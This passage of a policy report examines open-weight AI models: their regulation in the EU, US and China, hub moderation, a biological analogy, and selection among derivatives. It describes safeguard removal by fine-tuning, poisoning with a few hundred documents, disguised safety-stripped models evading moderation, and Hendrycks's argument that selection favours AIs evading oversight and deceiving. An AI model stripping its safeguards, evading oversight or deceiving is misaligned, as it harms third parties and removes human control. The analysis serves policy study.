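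Meta could enforce such terms against a large company, which has a known address, money and a reputation to protect, but it may never learn that an anonymous hobbyist exists. Licences also aren't always passed on to derivatives, and about 15% of derivatives on Hugging Face carry a different licence from their parent. Gates and licences therefore work best against the users least likely to do serious harm.

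### What Hugging Face removes

A hub can act against uploaders in any country. Hugging Face's content policy forbids illegal material, sexual content involving children, sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows, and material meant for harassment or cyberattacks. The company can label a model as unsuitable for some audiences, restrict access to it or remove it.

In June 2022 Hugging Face restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board and used to write new posts. Civitai, a hub for image models, did not ban models of real people until May 2025. That July, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, where the descriptions no longer showed what the models were for.

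The company evidently doesn't treat removing refusals as a violation in itself, because thousands of models that advertise it have stayed up for years. That is defensible, since security testers and researchers use these models too. Uploaders could also easily evade a ban by leaving such wording out of a model's name, and deleting one copy of a popular model seldom makes it unavailable.

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's hardware. The announcement mentions improving safety and model evaluation, but includes no commitment to keep or change the rules on what people may upload.

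Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI that it could use to hurt rivals. As of 4 December, the companies still expected to complete the $12.9 billion purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators allow it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

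Nvidia's proposed purchase of Hugging Face has not changed moderation on the site so far. If it goes through, Nvidia will have more money for moderation than Hugging Face has today. It will also have a commercial reason to keep as many models as possible on the site, because people who run models at home or in their own data centres buy chips. A government that wanted some class of model removed could put pressure on Nvidia, which depends on export licences for much of its business.

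### Duties on people who run models

Businesses that build services on open models are easier to find than the people who make derivatives. The EU's AI Act calls these businesses deployers and requires them to disclose deepfakes. Those that use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring will also have to provide human oversight and keep records. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, which The National Law Review published in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027, or August 2028 in some cases.

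The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It gives regulators a clear case against a company that sells such an app in the EU, but they will find it much harder to enforce it against someone who combines an image model with a downloaded adapter at home.

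The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate pictures of someone without their consent, including pictures made with AI. Since May 2026, websites have had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. The advantage of regulating the images is that prosecutors don't have to show which model made them. The law doesn't cover images that stay on the maker's computer.

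Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has unusually detailed rules for AI services hosted in the country, especially on political censorship, and that people there must verify their identity to reach a large audience online. Someone in China who runs an open model privately is not covered by the rules for services but is still subject to controls on what they post online.

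### How the EU treats developers and modifiers

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models themselves, a category that in practice starts at about 10²³ arithmetic operations of training. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence gets lighter treatment, but only if the model is below 10²⁵ operations.

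| Who | Main duties under the model rules |
|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Developer of an open model without systemic risk | The copyright policy and the summary |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk, open or closed | All of the above, plus risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
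| Someone who modifies a model with more than a third of its original training compute | The duties of a developer, limited to the modification |
| Someone who modifies a model with less | Normally none as a model developer |

Publishing the weights isn't enough to qualify for the lighter treatment. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded licences that limit a model to non-commercial use or restrict companies with many users. Meta's 700-million-user condition would therefore disqualify Llama.

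The one-third threshold comes from the same guidelines. The Commission wanted a simple test of whether someone had changed a model enough to count as the developer of a new one. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so for a fully fine-tuned model the share is about

tokens used for fine-tuning / tokens used for the original training

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, then attacked them with further training on up to 305 million. The models are too small for the EU's rules to cover, but they illustrate how little compute it can take to modify a model compared with training it. The largest attack used 0.06% of the original compute. Reaching a third of the original compute would have taken about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many. Quantization and merging use almost no compute.

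If the modifier of a systemic-risk model can't find out or estimate its training compute, the guidelines use a fallback figure of a third of 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that many operations would take about 2.3 million card-hours and cost about $6.5 million at the March 2026 price. The fallback for smaller models is a hundred times lower and would cost about $65,000. Removing a model's refusals typically costs far less than either amount.

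The threshold therefore spares hobbyists and small companies a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't measure danger. A company could cross it by teaching a model Finnish, while someone who removes a model's safeguards stays far below it. In practice the Act leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer, who has to assess the risks before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, restrict their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it has much less power over anonymous uploaders.

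### What the United States restricts

The US government has mostly encouraged open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed them, and a year earlier the Commerce Department under President Biden had recommended against restricting them. The success of Chinese models has since made the policy less settled. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their closed models without permission, and some officials have suggested restrictions in response. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

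According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the US government had not imposed a general ban on these models by mid-October 2026. Nor had it put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. Zhou describes a narrower approach that combines bans on government purchases, support for American open models and technical measures by companies. Anthropic, for instance, changed its service to make it harder for customers to extract its models' reasoning. Such measures can slow the distillation of new closed models, but they have no effect on weights already public.

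The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two closed models shows how far export controls can reach when a developer still holds the weights. Khawam argues that once the weights are published, these controls can work only if applied at the right chokepoints. A more sceptical Just Security article on software export bans argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

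A licensing system for weights could also conflict with the US Constitution. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows whether weights count as speech, and that any such system should include free speech protections either way.

### China's open releases and its draft export rules

China's government has allowed its companies to publish some of the world's best open models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and for measures against loss of control. Webster therefore disagrees with people who took the speech as a full endorsement of open weights, and thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance openness and security.

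The Chinese government has had good reasons to wait before restricting open releases. They have won Chinese companies users, investment and attention abroad, while limited access to chips makes it hard for those companies to serve many customers themselves. They also put pressure on American companies' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy, because the state already monitors the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise. A cyberattack on Chinese interests seems more likely to do so.

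On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them involving AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that it would also prohibit exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find security flaws. The ministries say the revision is routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

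AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft covers deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not online access to them. The American order to Anthropic, by contrast, treated online access by foreigners as an export. China's approach makes more sense as a way to keep control of a technology, because a customer who sends questions to a server in China never receives the weights.

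It is unclear whether uploading weights to a public hub would count as deployment abroad. If it did, Chinese developers might have to keep their most capable models closed while still selling access to them. The final rules were pending in late October, when people could already download GLM-5.3, a capable model from Z.AI.

### The case for openness

In July 2026 many of the largest American technology companies signed a letter in favour of open weights. They argue in the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, that open models widen access to AI, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they depend on. Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the signatories also expected restrictions to drive users to Chinese systems. Several signatories, most obviously Nvidia, would profit from open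 models, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

Research is the benefit of releasing weights with the clearest evidence. Most of the experiments on inherited backdoors, lost refusals and failed safeguards needed full access to a model's weights. TAR, for example, looked strong until outsiders with a copy of the weights tested it. Nobel and colleagues caution that outsiders can find a flaw in an open model more easily than they can explain it, because they usually can't see the training data.

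Openness also has clear privacy advantages. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company, whereas a customer who fine-tunes a closed model has to upload the training data.

Open models can help small companies compete, because a company can build a product on one without paying for the original training or worrying that the developer will raise its prices. But Nobel and colleagues point out that the company still depends on the developer for the next generation. They argue that nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3 without the data. They overstate their case in saying that outsiders can't change a model's architecture, since Ng did so by duplicating layers. However, Ng's method didn't produce anything like a new generation.

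CFG warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models to escape American companies exchange one dependency for another. They do depend on Chinese developers for future models, but a European company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it if Alibaba stops publishing, which would not be possible if Alibaba had only sold access.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, presents ownership as the strongest argument for open weights. The post argues that if people come to depend on AI for most of their work, those who own a copy of a model will be much freer than those who rent one under a company's rules.

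### The case for limits

Few prominent participants in the debate openly call for a complete ban. Anthropic did not sign the letter and said it supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities. Astral Codex Ten calls this ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic sells only closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

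An article in Tech Policy Press argues more explicitly for limits. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says their developers should have the same duty as others to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This would be fair to closed developers, but open developers would find the duty much harder to meet because they give up control of a model when they release it. The most capable open models might fail if regulators held them to the same standard of risk as closed ones.

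Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, believes open models slow progress because they discourage companies from investing in better ones, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. A company that spends billions on a model has less time to recover the money if people can soon download something similar for free. The center replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. So far the evidence favours the center, since American companies have kept increasing their spending even though open models have trailed by only about six months for several years.

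The sharpest disagreement is over when to act. CFG argues that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. An Astral Codex Ten post favors waiting because it predicts that AI will make attacks slightly worse before it makes them catastrophic, so a small disaster will probably come first and governments will then react quickly. The post acknowledges that because bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, a dangerous model might arrive before anyone has attempted a smaller attack.

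A government that waits for an attack with an open model before acting can stop the next release, but the model the attacker used remains available, along with every derivative. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if the models already public at the time of the first serious attack can't be used for much worse attacks. That risk may be tolerable for ordinary hacking, because defenders can repair their software, but it is much harder to justify for biological weapons.

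### When one country acts alone

A national limit can stop a country's developers from publishing new base models, but it can't bind foreign developers or remove copies that people hold elsewhere. Hedlin argues in Just Security that if the United States ended its open releases, universities, small companies and most governments would still need models they could adapt, and would turn to Chinese ones. Hedlin reports that most of the capable open models are already Chinese, so the US would give up influence over how developers build such models and gain little safety. Hedlin wants the US to treat safer open models as a national priority instead.

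A US ban on Chinese models would mainly affect law-abiding American companies, many of which now build on them. Criminals could download the same files from a foreign site. A ban could still serve other purposes, such as keeping possible backdoors out of government computers.

China is in a stronger position to limit the supply. Webster has no doubt that its government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. If it did, the best open models would soon fall further behind the closed ones, at least until developers in other countries caught up. A joint limit by China and the United States would have a much larger effect than either country's alone. It would cap what future derivatives could inherit, but people would keep making derivatives of the models already released.

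Governments also have some control over the largest models through hardware. Webster notes that running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment, which most people who need it have to rent. A country with many data centres could require their owners to check who is renting and why. These checks would not affect an 8-billion-weight model on a laptop, and they would cover fewer models each year as smaller ones became more capable.

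## What sequestration does in organisms, and how far the comparison holds

Laws and hub rules govern the people who handle weights. Animals limit inherited changes through the way their bodies develop, and biologists still disagree about why that protection evolved. The comparison with released weights holds for only some of their explanations.

### Fewer divisions, fewer inherited mutations

A cell copies its DNA each time it divides, and the copy sometimes contains an error. If each division has a chance u of introducing a harmful mutation, the chance that a line of cells has at least one after n divisions is

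1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

Suppose u is 0.001. An embryo that sets its germ cells aside after three divisions and then keeps them idle passes on a risk of 0.3%, compared with about 3% for an organism that makes its eggs from body tissue after thirty divisions.

*Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?* (Vadlamudi and Aanen, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of cell on the way to an egg or sperm. Germ-stem cells can still produce both body cells and reproductive cells, while germline cells produce only reproductive ones. Offspring can inherit a mutation from either kind. Early sequestration shortens the germ-stem cell stage, when the cells that are building the body can still pass on their errors. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* completes that stage in four divisions. If researchers remove its first germ cells, the embryo develops normally but the adult has no eggs or sperm, because no body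 cell can replace them.

Sequestration helps less if the germ cells keep dividing afterwards. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* (Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues, 2016) reports that the cells that produce human sperm have divided about 30 times by puberty and 400 times by the age of 30. At the made-up rate above, 400 divisions would bring the risk to 33%. Some of these mutations make sperm-producing cells multiply faster, so they become more common in a man's sperm as he ages, and they cause developmental disorders in his children.

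### Buss and conflict among cells

In a 1987 book, the biologist Leo Buss proposed a different reason for sequestration. *Evolution of individuality by Leo W. Buss* (Seger, 1988) summarises the patterns Buss wanted to explain. Animals seldom reproduce by shedding pieces of themselves, often die of cancer and almost always sequester a germline. Plants are the opposite on all three counts. Buss thought that both patterns result from conflict between genetically different lines of cells in the same body.

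Some mutations, which biologists metaphorically call selfish, help a cell multiply while harming the body around it. If any cell can give rise to eggs, a line of cells with such a mutation can spread through the body and then into the next generation. But if the germline separates early, a mutant line that later arises in the body dies with it, and a body cell's genes can reach the next generation only through the related germ cells it helps support. On this view, plants can do without early sequestration because their rigid cell walls keep mutant lines from spreading far.

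The main objection is that a single-cell bottleneck already provides much of this protection against selfish mutations. Suppose 10% of a parent's cells carry a selfish mutation. If each offspring grows from one random cell, 10% of the offspring have the mutation in every cell and the rest lack it. If each offspring grows from a clump of 20 random cells, 88% start with at least one mutant cell, and nearly all of those are mixtures in which the mutant line can keep spreading at the expense of normal cells. With a single-cell bottleneck, an organism that inherits the mutation has no normal cells to exploit and usually loses in competition with healthy organisms.

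*The Evolution of Multicellularity* (Grosberg and Strathmann, 2007) gives an example from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather to form a structure that releases spores. Most mutants that take more than their share survive only alongside normal cells. On their own they build abnormal structures and die. Grosberg and Strathmann found little evidence that selfish mutations arise in bodies often enough to overwhelm a bottleneck, and they conclude that sequestration is not an essential defence. A mutation could get past a bottleneck if it made cells behave normally among their own kind and exploit others only in a mixture, but they think such mutations are less likely to arise.

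Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Lineages that set aside a germline early had more cell types for their size. A bottleneck in every generation made no significant difference to the number of cells or cell types. The link with the germline disappeared when the researchers left out animals, which weakens the apparent support for Buss. Early sequestration evolved very few times in their data, perhaps once in animals and once in a group of green algae. The algae did not become more complex afterwards, so some other peculiarity of animals could explain the result. A bottleneck every few generations may also suppress conflict about as well as one in every generation, in which case the comparison would not detect the benefit of bottlenecks.

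### The mitochondrial explanation

Radzvilavicius and colleagues accept the bottleneck objection and look for the answer instead in the genes of mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Mitochondria have their own small genomes, which most animals inherit only from the mother. When a cell divides, it doubles its many mitochondria and splits them at random between the two daughter cells, so one daughter may get more faulty mitochondria than the other.

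More divisions therefore add copying errors, but they also make eggs differ more from one another, so some eggs end up with very few faulty mitochondria. If a cell starts with 50 mitochondria, ten of them faulty, the faulty share varies between its descendants with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points after three divisions and about 12 after ten. If each division also makes 1% of the healthy mitochondria faulty, the average faulty share is 22% after three divisions and 28% after ten, but the best eggs can still be better after ten because the spread is wider. If each division spoils 5% instead, the averages are 31% and 52%, and the wider spread no longer makes up for the extra errors.

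In the researchers' model, the fitness of a cell with m faulty mitochondria out of M is

1 − s(m/M)²

where s is the severity of the fault. With s at 1, a cell with 20% faulty mitochondria loses only 4% of its fitness, while one with 60% loses 36%. The researchers simulated whether a gene for early sequestration would spread. It did when copying errors were common compared with background damage, such as damage from ultraviolet light, which builds up whether or not a cell divides. When copying errors were rare, making eggs late from body tissue did better. This fits the low mitochondrial mutation rates of plants, sponges and corals. Giving the simulated organism more tissues made early sequestration less likely to evolve, which counts against the idea that complex bodies require it.

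The model is deliberately simple. Its standard organism makes eggs after only ten divisions and has far higher mutation rates than most real ones, although a version with 60 divisions gave the same pattern at rates about a hundred times lower. Lanfear doubts that the model applies to plants, because it leaves out the frequent rearrangements in their mitochondrial genomes and the faster-mutating genome in their chloroplasts. It also predicts that the cells leading to a plant's eggs should divide often, but in thale cress and tomato they come from a small, slowly dividing group of cells at the growing tip, which Lanfear calls a functional germline. The mitochondrial explanation is therefore a serious rival to Buss's for animals and a weaker one for plants.

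### Organisms that do without

Sequestration isn't essential, since many organisms manage without it. Nedelcu and May (2022), in *Group maintenance in clonal multicellularity*, report that long-lived conifers have some of the highest mutation rates per generation of any plant, animal or fungus, although their rate per year is very low. These mutations can even be useful, as one branch of a tree may acquire resistance to the insects that eat it and pass the resistance on through its seeds.

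*Adaptive Potential of Intracolonial Genetic Variability in Coral Populations* cites an estimate that a branching coral colony 30 centimetres across has accumulated 100 million mutations, counting both the coral and the algae that live inside it. *Mosaic Accumulation of Somatic Genetic Variation and Estimates of Age* found that many mutations stay rare within a colony of the Caribbean coral *Acropora palmata*. A mutation that gets into an egg or sperm, however, can be present in every cell of the offspring. The same study found fewer mutations than expected in protein-coding DNA, so the colony may be weeding out damaged cells, repairing its most important genes better, or both.

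Planarians are flatworms that can reproduce by tearing themselves in two, after which each piece regrows what it lacks. They don't set aside a germline early, and they don't pass through a single-cell bottleneck when they split. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) describes strains of one species that have reproduced only by splitting for decades in laboratories and seem to function as well as strains that reproduce sexually. However, individuals from populations that only split contain a wider mixture of mitochondrial genes, which gives competition between cell lines more variation to act on.

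In their 2022 review, Howe and colleagues conclude that most animals have the potential for conflict among their cells, but that open conflict, apart from cancer, appears rare. The clearest case in animals follows an unusual event, when colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus* fuse. Some strains then stop building the shared body and contribute only to eggs and sperm. The review also notes that biologists have little data on long-running competition among cells in planarians and similar animals, so some conflict may have gone unnoticed. Still, planarian worms have stayed healthy for decades, which is good evidence that the lack of a germline barrier gives harmful cell lines an opportunity without causing the body to break down.

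### Body cells that outlived their hosts

A cancer is a line of body cells that multiplies at the body's expense, and it normally dies with its host. *Approaches and methods to study wildlife cancer* lists 14 known exceptions: one in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and 11 in clams, mussels and related animals. In these transmissible cancers, the tumour cells themselves move to a new host and keep growing there.

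The dog tumour spreads through mating and probably began more than 4,000 years ago, according to *Transcriptomics of mussel transmissible cancer MtrBTN2 suggests accumulation of multiple cancer traits*. Tasmanian devils infect one another by biting, and some local populations have fallen by as much as 80%. *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers* traces one of the two devil cancers to a female and the other to a male. Both began in a Schwann cell, which wraps around nerves. Cancer cells from soft-shell clams can survive in seawater for days or weeks. *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam* describes such cancers as living on like asexual single-celled organisms.

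To spread to another animal, a tumour needs a physical route and must avoid rejection by the new host's immune system. *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* mentions a hypothesis that low genetic diversity among Tasmanian devils, and among the first dogs affected, made rejection less likely at the start. Unlike an ordinary cancer, which can adapt only during its host's lifetime, a transmissible one can go on adapting for thousands of years.

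The dog tumour never entered the dog germline, so puppies do not inherit it. It began as a body cell in one dog and survives today as a lineage separate from that of dogs.

### Can changes flow back to the developer?

These biologists do not write about AI models, so applying their work to released weights requires inference. One inference is that altering a downloaded copy is more like the start of a transmissible cancer, or less alarmingly a strawberry runner, than a germline mutation. The developer's own file doesn't change, so an open developer's line is as well protected as a closed developer's.

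The developer could still take in outsiders' changes by merging a derivative into its own model or by using the derivative as the parent of its next release. This is technically easy when the two models descend from the same base, but someone at the company has to decide to do it and can test the result first.

The other route is through text that derivatives write, which people publish and developers collect from the web to train their next base model. Suppose a training set has 10 trillion tokens and one in 100,000 came from derivatives with their safeguards removed. That amounts to 100 million tokens, or 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. In experiments, about 250 documents were enough to teach a model a rare behaviour. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because those documents all taught the same thing and stray text from many derivatives would not.

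A new base model also usually starts from fresh random weights. Tang and colleagues found that hidden traits passed only weakly between models with different starting weights, so the visible content of the training text is the likelier problem. Developers can filter that text, but they can inspect a single merge much more thoroughly than trillions of tokens. An animal's anatomy blocks the equivalent route without any inspection.

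### No body to protect

Buss's theory requires an organism whose cells succeed or fail together, and released models have no obvious equivalent. A family of derivatives is more like a species, or a field of strawberry plants, than a body. The derivatives on a hub do not depend on one another, so if one behaves badly, the others work as well as before.

The copies of a closed model on a company's servers are closer to the cells of a body, since a scandal caused by one copy can damage the whole product. But those copies are identical and do not reproduce on their own, so there is no conflict among them for sequestration to suppress. A merged model does have parts that must work together, but when its parents' skills interfere, neither parent gains offspring from the interference. The harm from a version with its safeguards removed falls mostly on people, who are not part of the model family.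 The conflict explanation therefore gives no reason to expect a family of models to collapse because it lacks a protected germline. Planarians suggest that lacking one need not cause collapse in real bodies either.

The explanations based on copying errors do not apply well to released weights either, because downloads are exact copies and people usually change weights on purpose, often in similar ways.

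Another difference is that risk in an animal grows with the number of divisions in a line. Model families are mostly broad and shallow, so their risk depends on the number of branches. If each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing some dangerous change, a line three steps long would have a 0.3% chance of containing it. But the 170,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face would include about 170 new cases even if every one were made directly from an Alibaba model, so shortening the lines of descent would hardly help.

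### A bottleneck that lets some harm through

The comparison fits best at the bottleneck. Every member of a model family descends from one file and can inherit its flaws, so an attack that works on the base model may well work on many of its descendants. Grosberg and Strathmann mention a similar suggestion about bodies, that organisms made of genetically identical cells could be more vulnerable to disease. In insect colonies, more genetic variety can improve resistance to parasites.

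Each later derivative also starts as one set of weights, unless its maker merges several. So derivatives have a bottleneck in nearly every generation but no sequestration. The same is true of some simple green algae, such as *Gonium*, which have no separate germ cells. Any cell in the colony can divide to form a new colony.

In living things, a bottleneck helps because it exposes mutations to selection. An organism made entirely of selfish cells has to survive on its own, and it does badly. A derivative also has to do well on its own, and people soon abandon one that writes nonsense. But a model that has lost its refusals is no less useful to the people who want it, and for some users that loss is the main reason to choose it. The bottleneck therefore exposes damage that users notice and dislike, but changes that harm other people can pass through it indefinitely.

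### Which checks have a counterpart

Nedelcu and May describe several other ways bodies control mutant cells, but caution that many may have evolved for other reasons. Most human body cells can divide only a limited number of times because the ends of their chromosomes shorten. Damaged cells can kill themselves, and the immune system destroys some that do not. The last column of this table is inferred from the evidence on released models.

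| Check in organisms | Closest counterpart | Does it work for released weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Early germline sequestration | The developer keeps its own copy separate | Only for the developer's own line |
| Single-cell bottleneck | A derivative starts as one set of weights | Yes for faults that users dislike, no for harm to others |
| Limit on cell divisions | None | No, because files do not wear out |
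| Cell suicide, and mutations that weaken the mutant cell | Training that makes a tampered model unreliable | Partly, in early tests |
| Cancer needs several separate mutations | Several safeguards in the same weights | Little, because one round of training can remove them together |
| Immune system | Moderation by hubs | Only on the hub's own servers |
| Recognition of foreign cells | Tests of a model's ancestry | They identify relatives but block nothing |

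Bodies are strongly protected against cancer because a cell needs several mutations to become cancerous. In one kind of connective-tissue cell, six signalling pathways have to go wrong in humans, compared with two in mice. If each fault had an independent chance of one in a thousand, two would occur together once in a million cells and six once in a billion billion. A developer can't get the same protection by training six safeguards into a model, because one round of fine-tuning can remove them all, so their failures would not be independent.

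Mutations that weaken the mutant cell are a more promising example for developers to follow. In the green alga *Volvox carteri*, mutant cells that escape the normal limits on division also cope worse with stress. Russinovich's method of making tampered models give flawed answers is the closest equivalent so far, though attackers can partly bypass it.

Plants manage without early sequestration partly because their cell walls keep mutant cells from spreading. A company's servers contain a closed model in much the same way. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this barrier as well, so a harmful derivative, unlike a mutant plant cell, can spread.

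## Whether derivatives are bred by people or evolve beyond their control

Unlike a mutant cell, which spreads by dividing, a harmful derivative spreads because people copy it. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much that difference matters. If people decide which models to copy, derivatives resemble crops or dogs, and their traits should reflect what people want. If nobody controls the copying as a whole, the traits that become common may be whichever ones get a model copied.

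### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out in *The Selfish Machine?*, individuals must vary, variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness must be heritable. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to computer files.

Derivatives are better candidates for a model's offspring than downloads are, because they vary. A download is an exact copy, but a derivative differs from its parent in its weights, or at least in how precisely its maker stored them. Derivatives also reproduce at very different rates, since most have no derivatives of their own and a few have a great many.

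Heredity is less certain. A model's relatives predict its test scores moderately well, and compressed copies of safety-removed models comply with harmful requests about as readily as the originals. But Lewontin's 1970 wording requires a correlation between how much parents and their offspring contribute to future generations. The closest evidence from model hubs is that descendants of merged language models attract extra downloads. Reputation could explain some of this, since a well-known parent draws attention to its derivatives. The condition probably holds, because derivatives inherit useful abilities that people look for, but the correlation could be weak.

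Where all three conditions hold, the effect of selection is easy to calculate. Suppose a share p of models has some trait that derivatives always inherit. If models with the trait have w₁ derivatives each on average and the others have w₂, the trait's share of the next generation is

p × w₁ / (p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₂)

A trait that starts in 1% of models and leads to 1.5 times as many derivatives as models without it have takes 12 generations to reach a majority. After three generations, it reaches only 3.3%. Few lineages on Hugging Face are longer than three generations, so selection has had little time to build up changes within them. The result is the same whether people copy these models for the trait or never notice it.

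### Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

Much of the current debate responds to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that companies and armies will have to adopt whichever AI systems work best, and will reduce human oversight because it slows them down. He argues that selection among these systems will then favour selfish ones. For example, one company tells its AI not to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to do better and more companies will copy it, even if none of them wants a dishonest AI.

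"Selfish" here describes an effect and requires no motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, is mainly concerned with future AI agents that do much of the economy's work, but the argument covers derivatives too. He lists direct use of a downloaded model, fine-tuning and imitation among the ways AI systems pass on their traits. He stresses that the number of generations matters more than the time they take, and imagines millions of AI generations within a human lifetime, whereas the longest lineages on Hugging Face have nearly 40.

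An early response, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), criticized Hendrycks's argument as entirely verbal and asked for a formal model. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding does too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient. Selection reliably produces selfishness only when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. In their view, Hendrycks establishes only selection in the broad sense, but his conclusions require blind selection.

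They add that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines, for example, compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. The example doesn't carry over well to models with their safeguards removed, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines to protect themselves, while someone who uses a model for fraud harms other people.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. They distinguish two settings, according to the abstract on The Living Library. In a breeder setting, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication there reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

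One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, an experiment in digital evolution in which small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved among them, though nobody had planned it. This kind of harm doesn't require high intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates mammals, as Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, notes in its statement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

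Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. In a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they write that copying and changing open weights is cheap, and that users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions succeed. They conclude that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever holds users' attention or gets past filters, and criminals may select for the ability to attack.

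They also think it is unusually risky to select for the traits people want in AI. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep in a field, but a more intelligent model may be harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program only chooses moves, while people increasingly give language models tools that act on other computers.

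Their most useful point for hubs is that imperfect control favours whatever evades it. Antibiotics kill most bacteria, and the resistant survivors multiply. Suppose 1% of the safety-removed models on a hub have innocuous names, and the hub deletes 10% of these and 90% of the openly labelled ones. The disguised models now make up 8% of those left. If people then copy the survivors under the same names until the total recovers, the disguised share rises to 45% after a second round of deletions and 88% after a third.

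In practice, people do this deliberately. The users who moved banned deepfake models from Civitai to Hugging Face changed the descriptions themselves. The hub faces much the same problem whether evasion is deliberate or arises through selection, but deliberate evasion can happen in one step.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend that people keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems, and the HUN-REN statement says this control must be "absolute and complete". Nobody can have such control over weights that are already public, but it could apply to unreleased models or to agents that copy themselves. Partial control would favour whatever escapes it, which is the problem the three researchers describe.

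### Many selectors as many breeders

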